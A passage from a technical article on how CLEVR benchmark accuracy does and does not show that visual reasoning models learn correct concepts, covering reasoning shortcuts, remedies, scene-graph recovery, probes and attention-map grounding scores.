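Some CLEVR questions ask whether two objects have the same colour without naming any colour, such as "Is the large cube the same color as the metal sphere?" If the benchmark contained only these questions, a model would have to sort objects into eight classes, one for each colour, to answer them all. If it merged red with brown, it would give a wrong answer whenever a question compared a red object with a brown one. But nothing in the questions or answers would show which class is red. The model could attach the eight colour names to the classes in any of 8! = 40,320 ways without changing its answers, and 14,833 of those ways get every colour wrong.

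Questions that name a colour or ask for one remove this freedom. Suppose a model swaps red and blue. When asked for the colour of a red cube, it answers "blue". CLEVR balances its answers, so about a quarter of the questions about an object's colour have "red" or "blue" as the answer, and the model would get all of these wrong. When asked how many red things there are, it would count the blue ones and be right only if the two numbers were equal. If the same-colour questions have already separated the classes, seven questions of the form "What color is the cube?", each with a different answer, are enough to fix all eight names, since the last follows by elimination.

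A relabelling is not always a fault. An end-to-end network has no variable called "red", and it can represent red with any internal code that later layers decode correctly. In their 2025 paper, Bortolotti and colleagues allow for this by accepting a model's concepts as having the intended meaning if they match the true concepts apart from a reordering or renaming, and if the part of the model that computes the answer reverses that change.

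### What the full question mix fixes and what it leaves open

CLEVR's actual questions mention every size, colour, material and shape, and also ask for each one as an answer. A model that consistently used the wrong name for any of them could not score 99%. High accuracy is therefore better evidence of correct property names than of any other part of concept grounding.

Every metal object in CLEVR is shiny and every rubber object is matte, so even a perfect score cannot show whether a model has learned to recognise metal or only shininess. Testing this would require a picture of dull metal or polished rubber, and CLEVR has none. The same problem arises with any two properties that always occur together in training, though no two of CLEVR's labelled attributes (size, colour, material and shape) are linked in this way.

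CLEVR tests spatial relations less directly, because "left" and "behind" appear in questions but are never answers. A model that swapped left and right would pick out the wrong object in many questions, so answering correctly requires the right direction for each relation, but not the right location for each object. CLEVR's rule for "right of" depends only on which of two objects lies further along an axis, so a model can distort the positions in any way that preserves their order. In the invented scene used earlier, the five objects stand at 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 from left to right. A model that placed them at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50 would answer every question about them correctly. CLEVR also doesn't test how a model treats two objects that are almost level with each other, since the generator leaves a margin between objects to avoid such cases.

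The answers constrain the intermediate steps least of all. To find the metal sphere in that scene, a model can select the spheres, A and B, and then keep the metal one. It can also select the metal objects, A, D and E, and then keep the sphere, or look for metal spheres in a single step. All three methods end with A. These differences are harmless in themselves, but they matter to anyone who reads a model's intermediate outputs as an explanation of its answer, because a high score is not evidence that those outputs mean what their labels suggest. The wrong programs that led IEP to correct answers are a more serious example of this problem.

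### Two test worlds modelled on CLEVR

One of the rsbench tasks, CLE4EVR, is a simplified relative of CLEVR. The images show three-dimensional objects in ten shapes, ten colours, three sizes and two materials, although the generator defaults to nine shapes and eight colours. The only question is whether the scene contains two objects with the same colour and the same shape. The task comes from a 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues. According to Bortolotti and colleagues, its advantage is that its shortcuts are easy to determine, whereas CLEVR usually gives a model labels for every concept, which hides whether it would have learned the right concepts without them.

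According to the rsbench paper, missing combinations in the training data make the problem worse. If no scene has both pink rings and gray spheres, for example, a model can merge different shapes and colours. It might mistake blue cones for red pyramids and vice versa, even if it processes each object separately. The paper also states that once the training set covers all colours and shapes, the only shortcuts left are those that attribute one object's properties to another. This seems too optimistic, because the rule only checks whether colours match and whether shapes match. A model could therefore rename all the colours and all the shapes without changing any answers. With ten of each, there are (10!)², or about 13 trillion, ways to do this. CLE4EVR is close to the imaginary CLEVR that asks only same-colour questions.

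The paper's experiments use tasks other than CLEVR. The most similar is Kand-Logic, which has flat drawings of squares, triangles and circles in red, blue and yellow. Each input is several drawings, and the model has to predict whether they follow the same pattern, such as "all the shapes have different colours". The table gives average F1 scores over ten training runs. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's detections that are correct, with recall, the share of what is present that the model detects.

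| System | F1 on answers | F1 on concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Classifier using CLIP features | 0.99 | 0.32 |

Random guessing among three equally common shapes or colours would give about 0.33, so none of the three systems did much better than chance on the concepts. The figure for CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, is the least certain. The classifier doesn't output concepts, so the researchers had to extract them from its internal activity, and they warn that their method can make the concepts look worse than they are. This caveat doesn't apply to DeepProbLog, because its logic directly uses the concepts that scored 0.25.

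The second test world, CLEVR-Hans, deliberately includes a misleading property. *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) introduced it and uses the comparison with the horse Clever Hans. The images are divided into classes, and in the training set an irrelevant property appears alongside the properties that define a class. For example, suppose a class is defined by a large cube, and all its large cubes in training are gray. A model could then learn to look for something gray. The paper found that neuro-symbolic concept learners can make this mistake too.

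In CLEVR-Hans, a model might recognise gray things and cubes perfectly and still base its decision on the wrong property, which is a different fault from giving a concept the wrong name. A heat map of the image would not reveal this, because the colour gray and the cube are in the same place. *Right for the Right Concept* therefore lets people correct the model in terms of concepts, for example by specifying that colour is irrelevant to a class. An extra term in the training objective applies that correction to many images at once.

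In their 2025 paper, Bortolotti and colleagues use the term "joint reasoning shortcut" for both kinds of fault in models that learn the rule as well as the concepts. In one example, the training set for the parity task has no pairs with an even digit before an odd one. A model can reduce each digit to 0 or 1 and subtract the second from the first, which works on all the training pairs but fails on the missing ones. Among the models that reached CLEVR's ceiling, NS-VQA and NS-CL run fixed logical operations, so once they have parsed a question correctly, only their concepts can be wrong. FiLM and MAC also learn how to compute the answer, so errors in that computation can go unnoticed too.

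### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts and penalise the model for getting them wrong, as NS-VQA does with its annotated objects. Labels are expensive outside computer-generated worlds, and Marconato and colleagues point out that in the worst case every possible combination of concepts needs them, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and get the rest wrong. Restricting the network greatly reduces the number of labels needed. A single CLEVR object can have any of 96 combinations of properties, and a scene of ten objects has far more, but a network that judges each property of each object separately only has to learn fifteen values.

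Adding a second task can also rule out shortcuts, because the same concepts then have to satisfy two rules, but it is easy to choose the wrong task. In the digit example, suppose the model also has to say whether the first digit is larger than the second. This excludes the shortcut in the table above, which reads the 3 and the 2 as 1 and 4, but not one that reads them as 4 and 1. Marconato and colleagues recommend asking for the product instead, which they say leaves only the correct reading. This isn't quite right with just the two training examples, because addition and multiplication both ignore order. A model that reads every 4 as 5 and every 5 as 4 still gets the sum 9 and the product 20. Using sum, product and comparison together does leave only the correct reading. Each added task needs its own labels, which CLEVR generates automatically from its scene graphs. CLEVR's mixture of questions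 also helps in this way, because the colour questions determine which name belongs to which colour, and the same-colour questions leave that open.

A network's architecture can rule out shortcuts without any labels. When the task is to tell whether two images, each of a 0 or a 1, show different digits, a network that processes both images together has 15 possible shortcuts, according to Marconato and colleagues. If it has to process each image separately and in the same way, the only one left is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. This approach requires separating the objects first. For scenes like CLEVR's, that usually means using a detector, which may itself have been trained on labelled boxes, as NS-CL's was. Separate processing also doesn't rule out any of the 40,320 colour namings, since each applies in the same way to every object.

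Another option that needs no labels is to make the model redraw the image from its concepts. It can't do that if it has merged red with brown, but it can if it has only named the colours wrongly, because the part that draws can learn to paint "blue" objects red. This method keeps concepts from merging but doesn't correct their names, and it requires an additional network.

Prototypes probably give the most improvement for the labelling effort. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) give the model a few labelled examples of each concept and have it classify new inputs by their distance from those examples in the network's internal space. With one example per concept, DeepProbLog's F1 on concepts rose from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic and from 4% to 96% on a digit-addition task where each training pair had two even digits or two odd digits. The theoretical guarantee assumes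 that inputs with the same concept form a cluster, which is plausible for CLEVR's eight flat colours but much less so for pedestrians in street scenes.

There is little evidence about which remedies remove shortcuts on CLEVR-like tasks. Marconato and colleagues compare ten remedies. They list two, concept labels and prototypes, as having removed all shortcuts on tasks based on CLEVR, and mark the other eight as untested there. Neither of the two removed every shortcut on photographs from a car's dashboard camera.

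### When shortcuts can be ruled out

The number of shortcuts depends on the rule and the data, so one can calculate it before training a model. The rsbench suite includes a program, countrss, that does this by turning the definition into a logical formula and counting its solutions. For the task of deciding whether three digits include an odd number of 1s, countrss found 24 possible mappings when the training set contained every combination and 192 when it contained a single example.

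For some models, a count of zero guarantees that any model that fits the data perfectly has the right concepts. The count covers only mappings that always turn a given concept into the same other concept, but a model's mapping might also be inconsistent, for example labeling a red object red half the time and blue the other half. Marconato and colleagues explain that for models built on probabilistic logic, such as DeepProbLog, any inconsistent shortcut is a mixture of consistent ones, so if there are no consistent shortcuts, there are no inconsistent ones either. Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for models that also learn the rule. They also report that in experiments the usual remedies, even in combination, often failed to meet the conditions.

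Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the question as a puzzle: do the rules allow exactly one assignment of concepts? In their example, four images show the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, one each. The model knows only that the first and last add up to 3 and that the middle two do as well. Eight assignments fit. Telling the model that the second image shows a 1 also fixes the third and leaves two assignments. (The paper gives four, which is the number if different images may have the same digit.)

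Takemura and colleagues offer a quick first test. If swapping two labels in a valid assignment produces another valid one, there is a shortcut. CLEVR's same-colour questions fail this test because red and blue can be swapped. Passing the test does not rule out a shortcut, because some rules allow three or more labels to rotate even though no two can be swapped. An exact answer requires searching all the assignments. They provide an algorithm for this and another that adds rules until only the intended assignment is left. They also prove that the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

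These guarantees are for models that make no mistakes, and even NS-VQA gets about two answers in a thousand wrong. A 2023 result by Wang and colleagues, restated by Marconato and colleagues, covers small errors. It applies when a model reads *k* objects separately with the same network, and *k* copies of one concept always give a different answer from *k* copies of another. Adding digits meets the second condition, because 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 have different sums, but checking whether two colours match doesn't, because two red objects and two blue ones both give "yes". When both conditions hold, the error rate on concepts is at most a constant times the *k*-th root of the error rate on answers. For two objects and 1% wrong answers, the root is 10%, so the concepts can be much less accurate than the answers even without any shortcuts.

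Without concept labels, researchers can train several models to high accuracy and check whether they use the same names for the same concepts. On a version of CLEVR with only same-colour questions, two models that had each learned a random assignment of names to colours would agree on one colour in eight, on average. Disagreement between accurate models is therefore a clear warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because the models may all have learned the same shortcut. Where concept labels exist, Marconato and colleagues consider direct comparison with them the most effective check. CLEVR's scene graphs provide these labels for the training and validation images.

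## Recovering the scene graph and removing parts of the model

Bergen, Bahdanau and O'Donnell (2021), in *Jointly Learning Truth-Conditional Denotations and Groundings using Parallel Attention*, tested a model that learns both where the objects are and what the words for them mean. They scored the objects, properties and relations that the model inferred from CLEVR's validation images against the true scene graphs. They also scored four altered versions of the model, two of them with a part removed (an ablation).

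The model builds on NS-CL and keeps its logical operations, but it has no ready-made object detector. Bergen and colleagues instead gave it the correct program for every question, in both training and testing, and started it with the visual features of a ResNet, an image-recognition network already trained on other pictures. It has to learn everything else, including where the objects are, from the answers.

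### How the model finds objects

The ResNet turns an image into a grid *I*, in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing one patch of the picture. A small convolutional network (CNN), which computes each cell's output from the cells around it, then produces a foreground map:

*F* = σ(CNN(*I*)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A cell of *F* close to 1 probably contains part of an object, and a cell close to 0 is probably background.

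The model has *n* slots, each of which can hold one object. It finds *n* local peaks in *F*, centres a soft spot of attention on each peak, and passes every spot through another small network. This gives each slot *i* a starting attention map *A*ᵢ.

The slots then adjust their maps over several steps. At each step, a slot also receives a scope, which is a map of the places that the other slots are leaving alone:

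*R*ᵢ = Π (1 − *A*ⱼ), multiplied over every other slot *j*.

If two other slots attend to a cell with weights 0.9 and 0.2, the scope there is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the cell is largely taken. The slot's next map is

new *A*ᵢ = σ(CNN(*I*, log *F*, log *R*ᵢ, log *A*ᵢ)).

The scope lets the network keep two slots from attending to the same object. Bergen and colleagues call the mechanism parallel attention because all slots update at the same time.

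After the last step, the model describes the object in slot *i* by a weighted sum of the image features:

*v*ᵢ = Σ *F* · *A*ᵢ · *I*, added up over all cells.

Bergen and colleagues included the foreground map *F* in this sum so that training on the answers could improve it. Without this second route, the corrections that training sends back through the network would be blocked at the step that picks out peaks.

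Scenes contain different numbers of objects, so some slots have to stay empty. Another network takes the features, the foreground, and the slot's map and scope as input, and outputs an objecthood value *h*ᵢ between 0 and 1, which is the model's confidence that the slot holds a real object.

### How the model answers

As in NS-CL, each concept has a learned vector *y*. To find an object's colour, the model applies a linear map *W* to *v*ᵢ, takes the dot product of the result with each colour's vector, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

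P(object *i* is red) = softmax(*y*_red · *W*_colour *v*ᵢ).

Slots without an object can take an extra "null" value. To score a spatial relation such as "behind", the model combines *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ into a vector *v*ᵢⱼ for the pair and computes σ(*z* *y*_behind · *v*ᵢⱼ), where *z* is a scaling factor. The model scores each relation separately, so the formula allows it to judge one object to be both left and right of another.

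The question's program then combines these values by fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true.

| Part of a question | What the model computes |
|---|---|
| red cube | for each slot, the smallest of its values for "red", "cube" and objecthood |
| red or blue | for each slot, the larger of its two values |
| *the* red cube | the slots' values, rescaled to add up to 1 |
| How many? | the sum of the slots' values |
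| Is there one? | the largest of the slots' values |

Suppose the question is "How many red cubes are there?" and only two slots matter. Each slot contributes its smallest value to the count. One slot holds a red cube and has the values 0.9 for "red", 0.8 for "cube" and 0.95 for objecthood, so it contributes 0.8. The other covers a patch of floor and has the values 0.6, 0.7 and 0.05, so it contributes 0.05. The count is 0.85. If the correct answer is 1, the squared error is 0.0225, and training raises only the smallest value in each slot, because the minimum depends on nothing else. This correctly raises the "cube" value for the red cube, but it also wrongly raises the objecthood value for the patch of floor. Both changes reduce the error, so this question alone can't be used to distinguish them, but an object that doesn't exist will cause errors on other questions about the scene.

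The image affects the model's answers only through these concept, relation and objecthood values. A researcher can therefore read the inferred scene graph that the model uses directly from these values, without training an extra classifier.

### Scoring an inferred scene graph

Bergen and colleagues report precision (the share of the model's reported values that are correct) and recall (the share of true values that the model recovers) separately for attributes and relations. The model loses recall when it overlooks an object and precision when it invents one.

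The invented scene from the earlier sections, for example, has five objects with four attributes each, which makes 20 attribute values. It also has 20 ordered pairs of objects. In each pair, the first object is either left or right of the second, and either behind or in front of it, so the 20 pairs give 40 relations.

A model might overlook the red cube D, mistake the rubber sphere B for metal, and judge the green cube C to be behind the gray sphere A when it is in front. It would then report four objects with 16 attribute values, one of them wrong. The four objects form 12 ordered pairs with 24 relations, two of which would be wrong because the mistake about A and C appears once in each direction.

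| | True | Reported | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute values | 20 | 16 | 15 | 93.8% | 75% |
| Relations | 40 | 24 | 22 | 91.7% | 55% |

The model would still correctly answer "green" to "What color is the cube to the right of the metal sphere?", because the green cube is the only cube it has found.

Missing an object lowers relation scores more than attribute scores, because every pair that includes the object is also lost. A model that found every object but guessed each left–right and front–back relation at random would score 50% on both relation measures.

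### Five versions of the model

Two of the altered versions change how slots depend on each other. In the sequential version, a slot's scope covers only the slots before it in a fixed order. In the recurrent version, the slots also update one after another within each step, and each uses the maps that earlier slots have just computed. Of the two ablations, one places the starting points of attention at random instead of on the peaks of the foreground map, and the other removes the scopes.

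The table combines the paper's accuracy figures with its scores for scene-graph recovery. (The full model appears in the paper under two names, "Parallel Attention" and "Competitive Attention".)

| Version | Answer accuracy | Attribute precision | Attribute recall | Relation precision | Relation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 98.9 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 98.9 |
| Sequential | 99.4 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.4 |
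| No scopes | 97.5 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 98.9 | 97.9 |
| Recurrent | 81.9 | 98.9 | 98.4 | 58.8 | 58.6 |
| No foreground initialisation | 67.9 | 93.9 | 74.9 | 62.3 | 49.5 |

The three versions with more than 97% accuracy recovered at least 97.9% on all four measures, so the check confirmed their grounding, in particular their concept grounding. A model that had sorted the colours correctly but attached the wrong names to them would have lost up to a quarter of its attribute score, and one that had swapped left and right would have lost half of its relation score, but none of the three showed either loss. This measurement agrees with the argument that CLEVR's mixture of questions leaves little room for wrong names.

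The scores don't apply to other models, even those with the same accuracy. MAC also reaches 98.9%, but it isn't forced to answer through named concepts, so a wider range of internal computations could produce that accuracy.

In the recurrent version, the objects and their attributes are almost all correct, but the relations are only about 9 points above the 50% expected from guessing. A model that had learned left and right but guessed at front and back would score about 75%, so this one had probably learned neither. Its answer accuracy of 81.9% indicates a fault but doesn't identify it, and also understates its severity. About 41% of the relations are wrong but only 18% of the answers are, because many CLEVR questions don't mention a spatial relation and others mention one that the answer doesn't depend on.

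This result is weak evidence about recurrent designs in general. Bergen and colleagues report that training was unstable and suspect exploding gradients, which are corrections that grow out of control as they pass back through many steps. Their training schedule began with simple scenes and questions and added spatial relations later, so training may have broken down at about the point where the model should have learned these relations.

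Without foreground initialisation, the model's errors are mostly missed objects. Recall divided by precision gives the number of reported values as a share of the true number. For attributes this is 74.9/93.9, or 80%, so the model overlooked roughly one object in five. Bergen and colleagues also take the low recall as a sign that the model found fewer objects. The relation scores are harder to interpret. Missing a fifth of the objects should remove about 36% of the pairs, but the model reported only about 21% too few relations. It may have reported contradictory relations for the same pair, or Bergen and colleagues, who don't give a formula, may have counted relations differently from the worked example.

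This ablation also qualifies the claim that the model learns from answers alone. Starting the slots on foreground peaks assumes that objects are separate, compact blobs, and accuracy fell by 31 points without this initialization. Removing the scopes lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. Bergen and colleagues trained a separate model for each version, so both results show what the model needs in order to learn. Disabling the scopes in a trained model would be a different experiment and might reduce accuracy more.

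The table gives one score per version and doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs, so the sequential version's half-point advantage may be chance. Bergen and colleagues call that version's 99.4% the state of the art, but NS-VQA had already reached 99.8% with the help of scene labels. Receiving the correct programs probably gave the model little advantage over systems that have to parse the question, because Mao and colleagues found that NS-CL's parser produced programs with the right answer more than 99.9% of the time.

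### Which reported object is which

Scoring an inferred scene graph requires first matching its slots to objects. Bergen and colleagues don't describe how they did this.

*Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures* (2022) explains the two usual methods for matching slots to objects. Loss matching measures how badly each slot's predictions fit each true object, then uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the smallest total error. Mask matching compares the region each slot covers with the true outlines of the objects. It doesn't depend on good predictions, but it works poorly when a model splits objects into fragments. *When Slots Compete* (2026) uses mask matching but discards any pair whose intersection over union (the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together) is below 0.1.

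The choice of pairing can change the result. Suppose a model given the invented scene reports only one cube, which is small, green and metal, at the position of the green rubber cube C. Three of its four attributes match C, and three also match the red metal cube D at the far left. The attribute score is the same either way, but pairing the reported cube with D makes its left–right relations to both spheres wrong.

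This gap in the description matters little for the three accurate versions of the parallel attention model. A lenient method could raise the attribute scores somewhat, but its wrong pairings would lower the relation scores, which are about 98% or higher. Mismatches probably don't explain the recurrent version's 59% either. There are 96 possible combinations of attributes, so an object in a ten-object scene has only about a 9% chance of matching another object on every attribute. The model also described nearly all objects correctly, so either method should have paired most of them properly.

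*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020) uses a stricter score, which counts a reported object as correct only if all four attributes match a true object within a set distance. In the worked example, three of the four reported objects would pass, giving 75% precision and 60% recall, compared with 93.8% and 75% when each attribute counts separately. The distance limit also tests the objects' exact positions, which the relations do not specify.

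Small error rates add up over a scene. The full model's attribute recall is 99.3%, but a scene with ten objects has 40 attribute values. At that rate, such a scene would have 0.28 missing or wrong values on average, so as many as 28% of these scenes could contain at least one.

The number of slots also affects the scores. *Adaptive Slot Attention* (2024) scored colour predictions on CLEVR scenes with the Jaccard index, which is the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of predicted and true values, counting each match once. Among models with a fixed number of slots, the one with six did best, but a model that chose the number for each image did better still. With only three slots, the predicted coordinates were worse than always guessing the average position. A low recovery score can therefore result from the wrong number of slots, which is easier to fix than a wrong concept.

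None of these scores measures whether a slot attends to the right part of the image. Each cell of the ResNet's grid carries information about its surroundings, so a slot could attend to a cell beside an object and still describe the object correctly. Bergen and colleagues show attention maps for a few scenes, in which the slots' attention covers the objects, but they don't measure how much the attention and the objects overlap.

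### Models that start with more information

What a good recovery score proves depends on what the model received in training.

| Model | How it learned to locate objects | How it learned attributes | What correct attributes show |
|---|---|---|---|
| NS-VQA | outlines in 4,000 images | labels in the same images | the model can reproduce its labels |
| NS-CL | boxes in 4,000 images | answers | answers were enough to teach the words |
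| Parallel attention | answers, starting from foreground peaks | answers | answers were enough to teach the words and find the objects |

Yi and colleagues trained NS-VQA's scene parser on images they rendered themselves, because CLEVR doesn't include object outlines. Its detector has 48 classes, one for each combination of shape, material and colour, and a second network estimates the coordinates. With this much supervision, we would expect the scene graphs to be correct. They are still worth checking, since NS-VQA answers questions using only the scene graph, but they aren't evidence that learning to answer questions leads to correct concepts. Yi and colleagues also tried the parser on photographs of boxes and rolls made of paper. It got most objects right but sometimes mistook a shadow for an object, which would lower precision.

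NS-CL is a better test of learning from answers. Mao and colleagues found lower accuracy on spatial relations because CLEVR's questions always apply a filter after a relation. In "cubes to the right of the sphere", for example, a mistake about whether a cylinder is on that side doesn't change the answer. Mao and colleagues therefore added questions like "What's the number of objects that are left of the cube?" to the training set. Bergen and colleagues mention no such addition, and their full model still recovered about 99% of the relations.

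Mao and colleagues also ran ablations, and replacing the pretrained image network with an untrained one lowered accuracy on shapes from 98.7% to 97.5% and hardly changed it on the other attributes. When they did not gradually increase the number of objects during training, the model did no better than random guessing, even on the simplest questions. CLEVR's answers contain enough information to determine the concepts, but a model may need carefully ordered training to extract it.

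Labels can even be a disadvantage when objects are hard to separate. In scenes from the video game Minecraft, where creatures often hide behind each other, NS-CL answered 93.3% of questions correctly and NS-VQA 87.7%. Mao and colleagues attribute the gap to the matching step in NS-VQA's training, which gives each detected box the label of a true box. A badly placed detection can therefore receive the wrong label.

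Programs can be scored as well as scenes, but the scores can be wrong. Yi and colleagues show an NS-VQA program with a superfluous step that intersects its result with the set of all objects. A step-by-step comparison would mark this program wrong, although it gives the correct answer on every possible scene. Mao and colleagues instead run each predicted program on the true scene graph and check the answer. But this accepts wrong programs that happen to give the right answer on that scene, which is the same weakness that answer accuracy has.

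Another approach is to replace part of a system with ground truth and see how much accuracy improves. In *Explainable and Explicit Visual Reasoning over Scene Graphs*, Shi, Zhang and Li (2018) did this with XNM, a module network that moves attention between the objects of a scene graph instead of between image regions. They trained it once on true scene graphs and once on graphs they extracted from the images using the attention maps of a trained TbD model.

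| | Correct programs | Programs from a parser |
|---|---|---|
| True scene graphs | 100% | 99.9% |
| Extracted scene graphs | 97.9% | 97.8% |

Parsing the questions lowers accuracy by 0.1 points and extracting the scene lowers it by 2.1, so nearly all of XNM's errors come from perception. However, part of the 2.1 points may come from misread features and not from misplaced objects. True graphs give XNM the names of the attributes, while extracted graphs give it visual features whose meaning it has to learn.

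Shi and colleagues sort the failures into three kinds. Inaccurate coordinates produce wrong relations but leave the attributes intact, as in the recurrent version of the parallel attention model. Objects hidden behind others go missing, which lowers recall. The system can also divide the scene wrongly, either by counting one object twice, which lowers precision, or by merging two identical neighbours into one, which lowers recall. Shi and colleagues give examples of each kind but don't say how common it is.

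### Models without object slots

FiLM, MAC, IEP and TbD have no slots to read out, and adding slots is not a simple solution. When Mao and colleagues replaced the image grid with a list of object features, TbD's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 84.1% and MAC's from 98.9% to 79.5%. They attribute the drops to the architectures, since the altered TbD treated the order of the objects as meaningful and MAC's attention is poorly suited to counting. A scene graph recovered from such a model would also reflect a different, less accurate model than the one whose score is in question.

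The simplest alternative is to ask questions that test one concept at a time, such as "How many red objects are there?" When Mao and colleagues did this, NS-CL averaged 98.7% and IEP 90.6%. The attention-based models MAC and TbD fell in between, more than 2 points behind NS-CL. But a model may answer wrongly because it miscounts or because it misidentifies red. IEP's scores for colour, material, shape and size all lie between 89.9% and 91.0%, which suggests that counting is its main problem, since a faulty concept should have lowered one score more than the others.

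A more direct method is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal values while the model stays fixed. For representations that aren't divided into objects, *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering* (2024) describes a probe that predicts the properties of all objects at once. It splits the output into one piece per object, then pairs the pieces with the true objects by loss matching.

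A probe can find information that the model it examines doesn't use, a drawback that the parallel attention model avoids. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) showed this in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, using CLEVR scenes of two objects. A linear probe on CLIP's image representation named the colour of a given object with 96% accuracy, even for pairings of colour and object absent from the probe's training data. But CLIP chose a correct caption over one with the colours swapped only 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The image representation records which colour belongs to which object, but CLIP makes almost no use of that information when it compares images with text. A linear adjustment to the text representations recovered much of the lost ability.

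In the same experiment, the 12% expected from guessing among eight colours is too low a baseline for the 96% result. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained a network to recognise which attributes were present without linking them to objects, and a probe on that network reached 66%. This is the fairer comparison, because knowing the two colours in a scene already narrows the choice to two.

A model can also contain information left over from earlier training. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained language models only on past-tense sentences, so tense was useless for the task. A probe could still tell past from present with up to 83% accuracy, about as well as in models trained on both tenses. Accuracy fell to between 60 and 63% when the models started from random word vectors instead of pretrained ones, so most of the information about tense came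 from the pretrained vectors. Models for CLEVR often start from pretrained image features too. If a probe finds colour inside such a model, researchers should also run it on the input features to see whether colour was already as easy to find there.

Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires changing the model's internal values and checking whether its answer changes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and passes information between them. Their model counted black squares and rectangles with 100% accuracy. They used activation patching, which copies a patch's internal values from one image into the processing of another, and compared the effects with what probes could read.

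The two methods gave conflicting results in both the middle and last layers. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from a patch containing an object, but replacing that patch's values no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, yet replacing the values did change the answer. When Huang and Chang replaced the values for a square in a one-object image with those for the same square in a two-object image, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2. A probe's success or failure therefore doesn't prove whether a model uses a concept.

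Recent work on vision-language models adds controls to this kind of test. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) overwrites the places where a probe succeeds with an average value, then does the same at random places, since any damage might lower accuracy. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) trains a second probe on the question without the image to measure how much the wording alone reveals. It also swaps internal states in both directions between pairs of examples that the model already answers correctly, and finds that the swaps change the answers at some layers but not at others. On CLEVR, such a pair could be two scenes that differ only in the colour of one cube. If a swap at some layer changes the answer from "red" to "blue", the model was using the cube's colour at that layer.

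## Comparing where the model looks with the objects that matter

Many CLEVR models produce attention maps while computing an answer, so researchers can check spatial grounding by comparing these maps with the positions of the relevant objects. Khan, Kuehne and colleagues (*Found a Reason for me?*, 2021) built a test set for this comparison, CLEVR-Answers. They trained eight models with accuracies between 96 and 99%, and the most accurate one had the lowest grounding score. Interpreting this result requires knowing how the maps were converted into scores, because the conversion can penalise a well-grounded model.

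### From a map to a score

Khan and colleagues kept CLEVR's training and validation scenes and generated ten new questions for each. To find the objects behind an answer, they followed the question's program backwards from its last function and took the objects used in the final step. In the invented scene from the earlier sections, the program for "What color is the cube to the right of the metal sphere?" ends by looking up the colour of the green cube C, so C gets a box but the sphere A does not. For a counting question, every counted object gets a box, so there are no boxes if the answer is zero.

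CLEVR records the centre of each object in the image but not its outline, so Khan and colleagues estimated bounding boxes from the objects' sizes and shapes. This gave them about 193,000 boxes for some 150,000 validation questions. They used the boxes only for scoring, not for training.

Turning an attention map into boxes takes three steps. First, an adjustable setting suppresses areas where the attention is nearly uniform. A threshold of 0.5 then separates strongly attended areas from the rest. Finally, each connected area above the threshold counts as one detected object, with a box around it.

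A detected box is correct if it matches a true box by more than 0.5. Khan and colleagues report two measures of the match. Overlap, which they define as intersection over detection, is the shared area divided by the area of the detected box. Intersection over union (IoU) also goes down if the detected box misses part of the true one. Suppose an object's true box covers 3 × 3 cells of the grid:

| Detected box | Overlap | IoU | Correct by |
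|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 cells inside the object | 100% | 44% | overlap only |
| the same 3 × 3 cells | 100% | 100% | both |
| 4 × 4 cells around the object | 56% | 56% | both |
| 5 × 5 cells around the object | 36% | 36% | neither |

Precision, recall and F1 are then computed as usual. MAC and Stack-NMN produce a new attention map at every step, and the relevant objects may appear in an intermediate map rather than the last one. Khan and colleagues therefore scored the step with the highest F1, which gives a model with 12 steps 12 chances of a high score. They chose this rule to give the existing models an advantage.

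### The most accurate model scores lowest

| Model | Steps | Answer accuracy | Overlap F1, best step | IoU F1, best step | IoU F1, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 4 | 97.70 | 34.55 | 19.73 | 9.25 |
| MAC | 6 | 98.00 | 38.24 | 16.42 | 6.73 |
| MAC | 12 | 98.54 | 37.27 | 11.57 | 3.62 |
| Stack-NMN | 9 | 96.18 | 59.12 | 42.11 | 32.96 |
| MAC with capsules | 4 | 96.79 | 57.23 | 29.71 | 15.77 |
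| MAC with capsules | 6 | 98.02 | 60.31 | 36.07 | 17.41 |
| MAC with capsules | 12 | 97.88 | 66.19 | 35.62 | 12.86 |
| Stack-NMN with capsules | 9 | 96.66 | 75.91 | 51.18 | 41.24 |

MAC with 12 steps answers 98.54% of the questions correctly, but its IoU F1 is only 11.57%, even at the best step. Among the four models without capsules (explained below), the ranking by IoU F1 is the reverse of the ranking by accuracy. MAC's IoU F1 also falls as it gets more steps, although each extra step is another chance to produce a matching map. The three versions of MAC are within four points of each other on overlap, so the claim that longer chains worsen MAC's grounding depends on the measure. The gap between MAC and Stack-NMN is large on both measures, but Stack-NMN, unlike MAC, also learned from program layouts.

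The question-only LSTM got just 12.2% on questions about an object's colour, so MAC, which answers almost perfectly, must be getting information about the right object from the image. Its F1 of 11.57% means that the thresholded maps fail to show where that information comes from, not that MAC rarely uses the relevant objects. Either MAC gets the information from cells that the maps do not highlight, or the scoring is too strict.

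### What lowers the score of a well-grounded model

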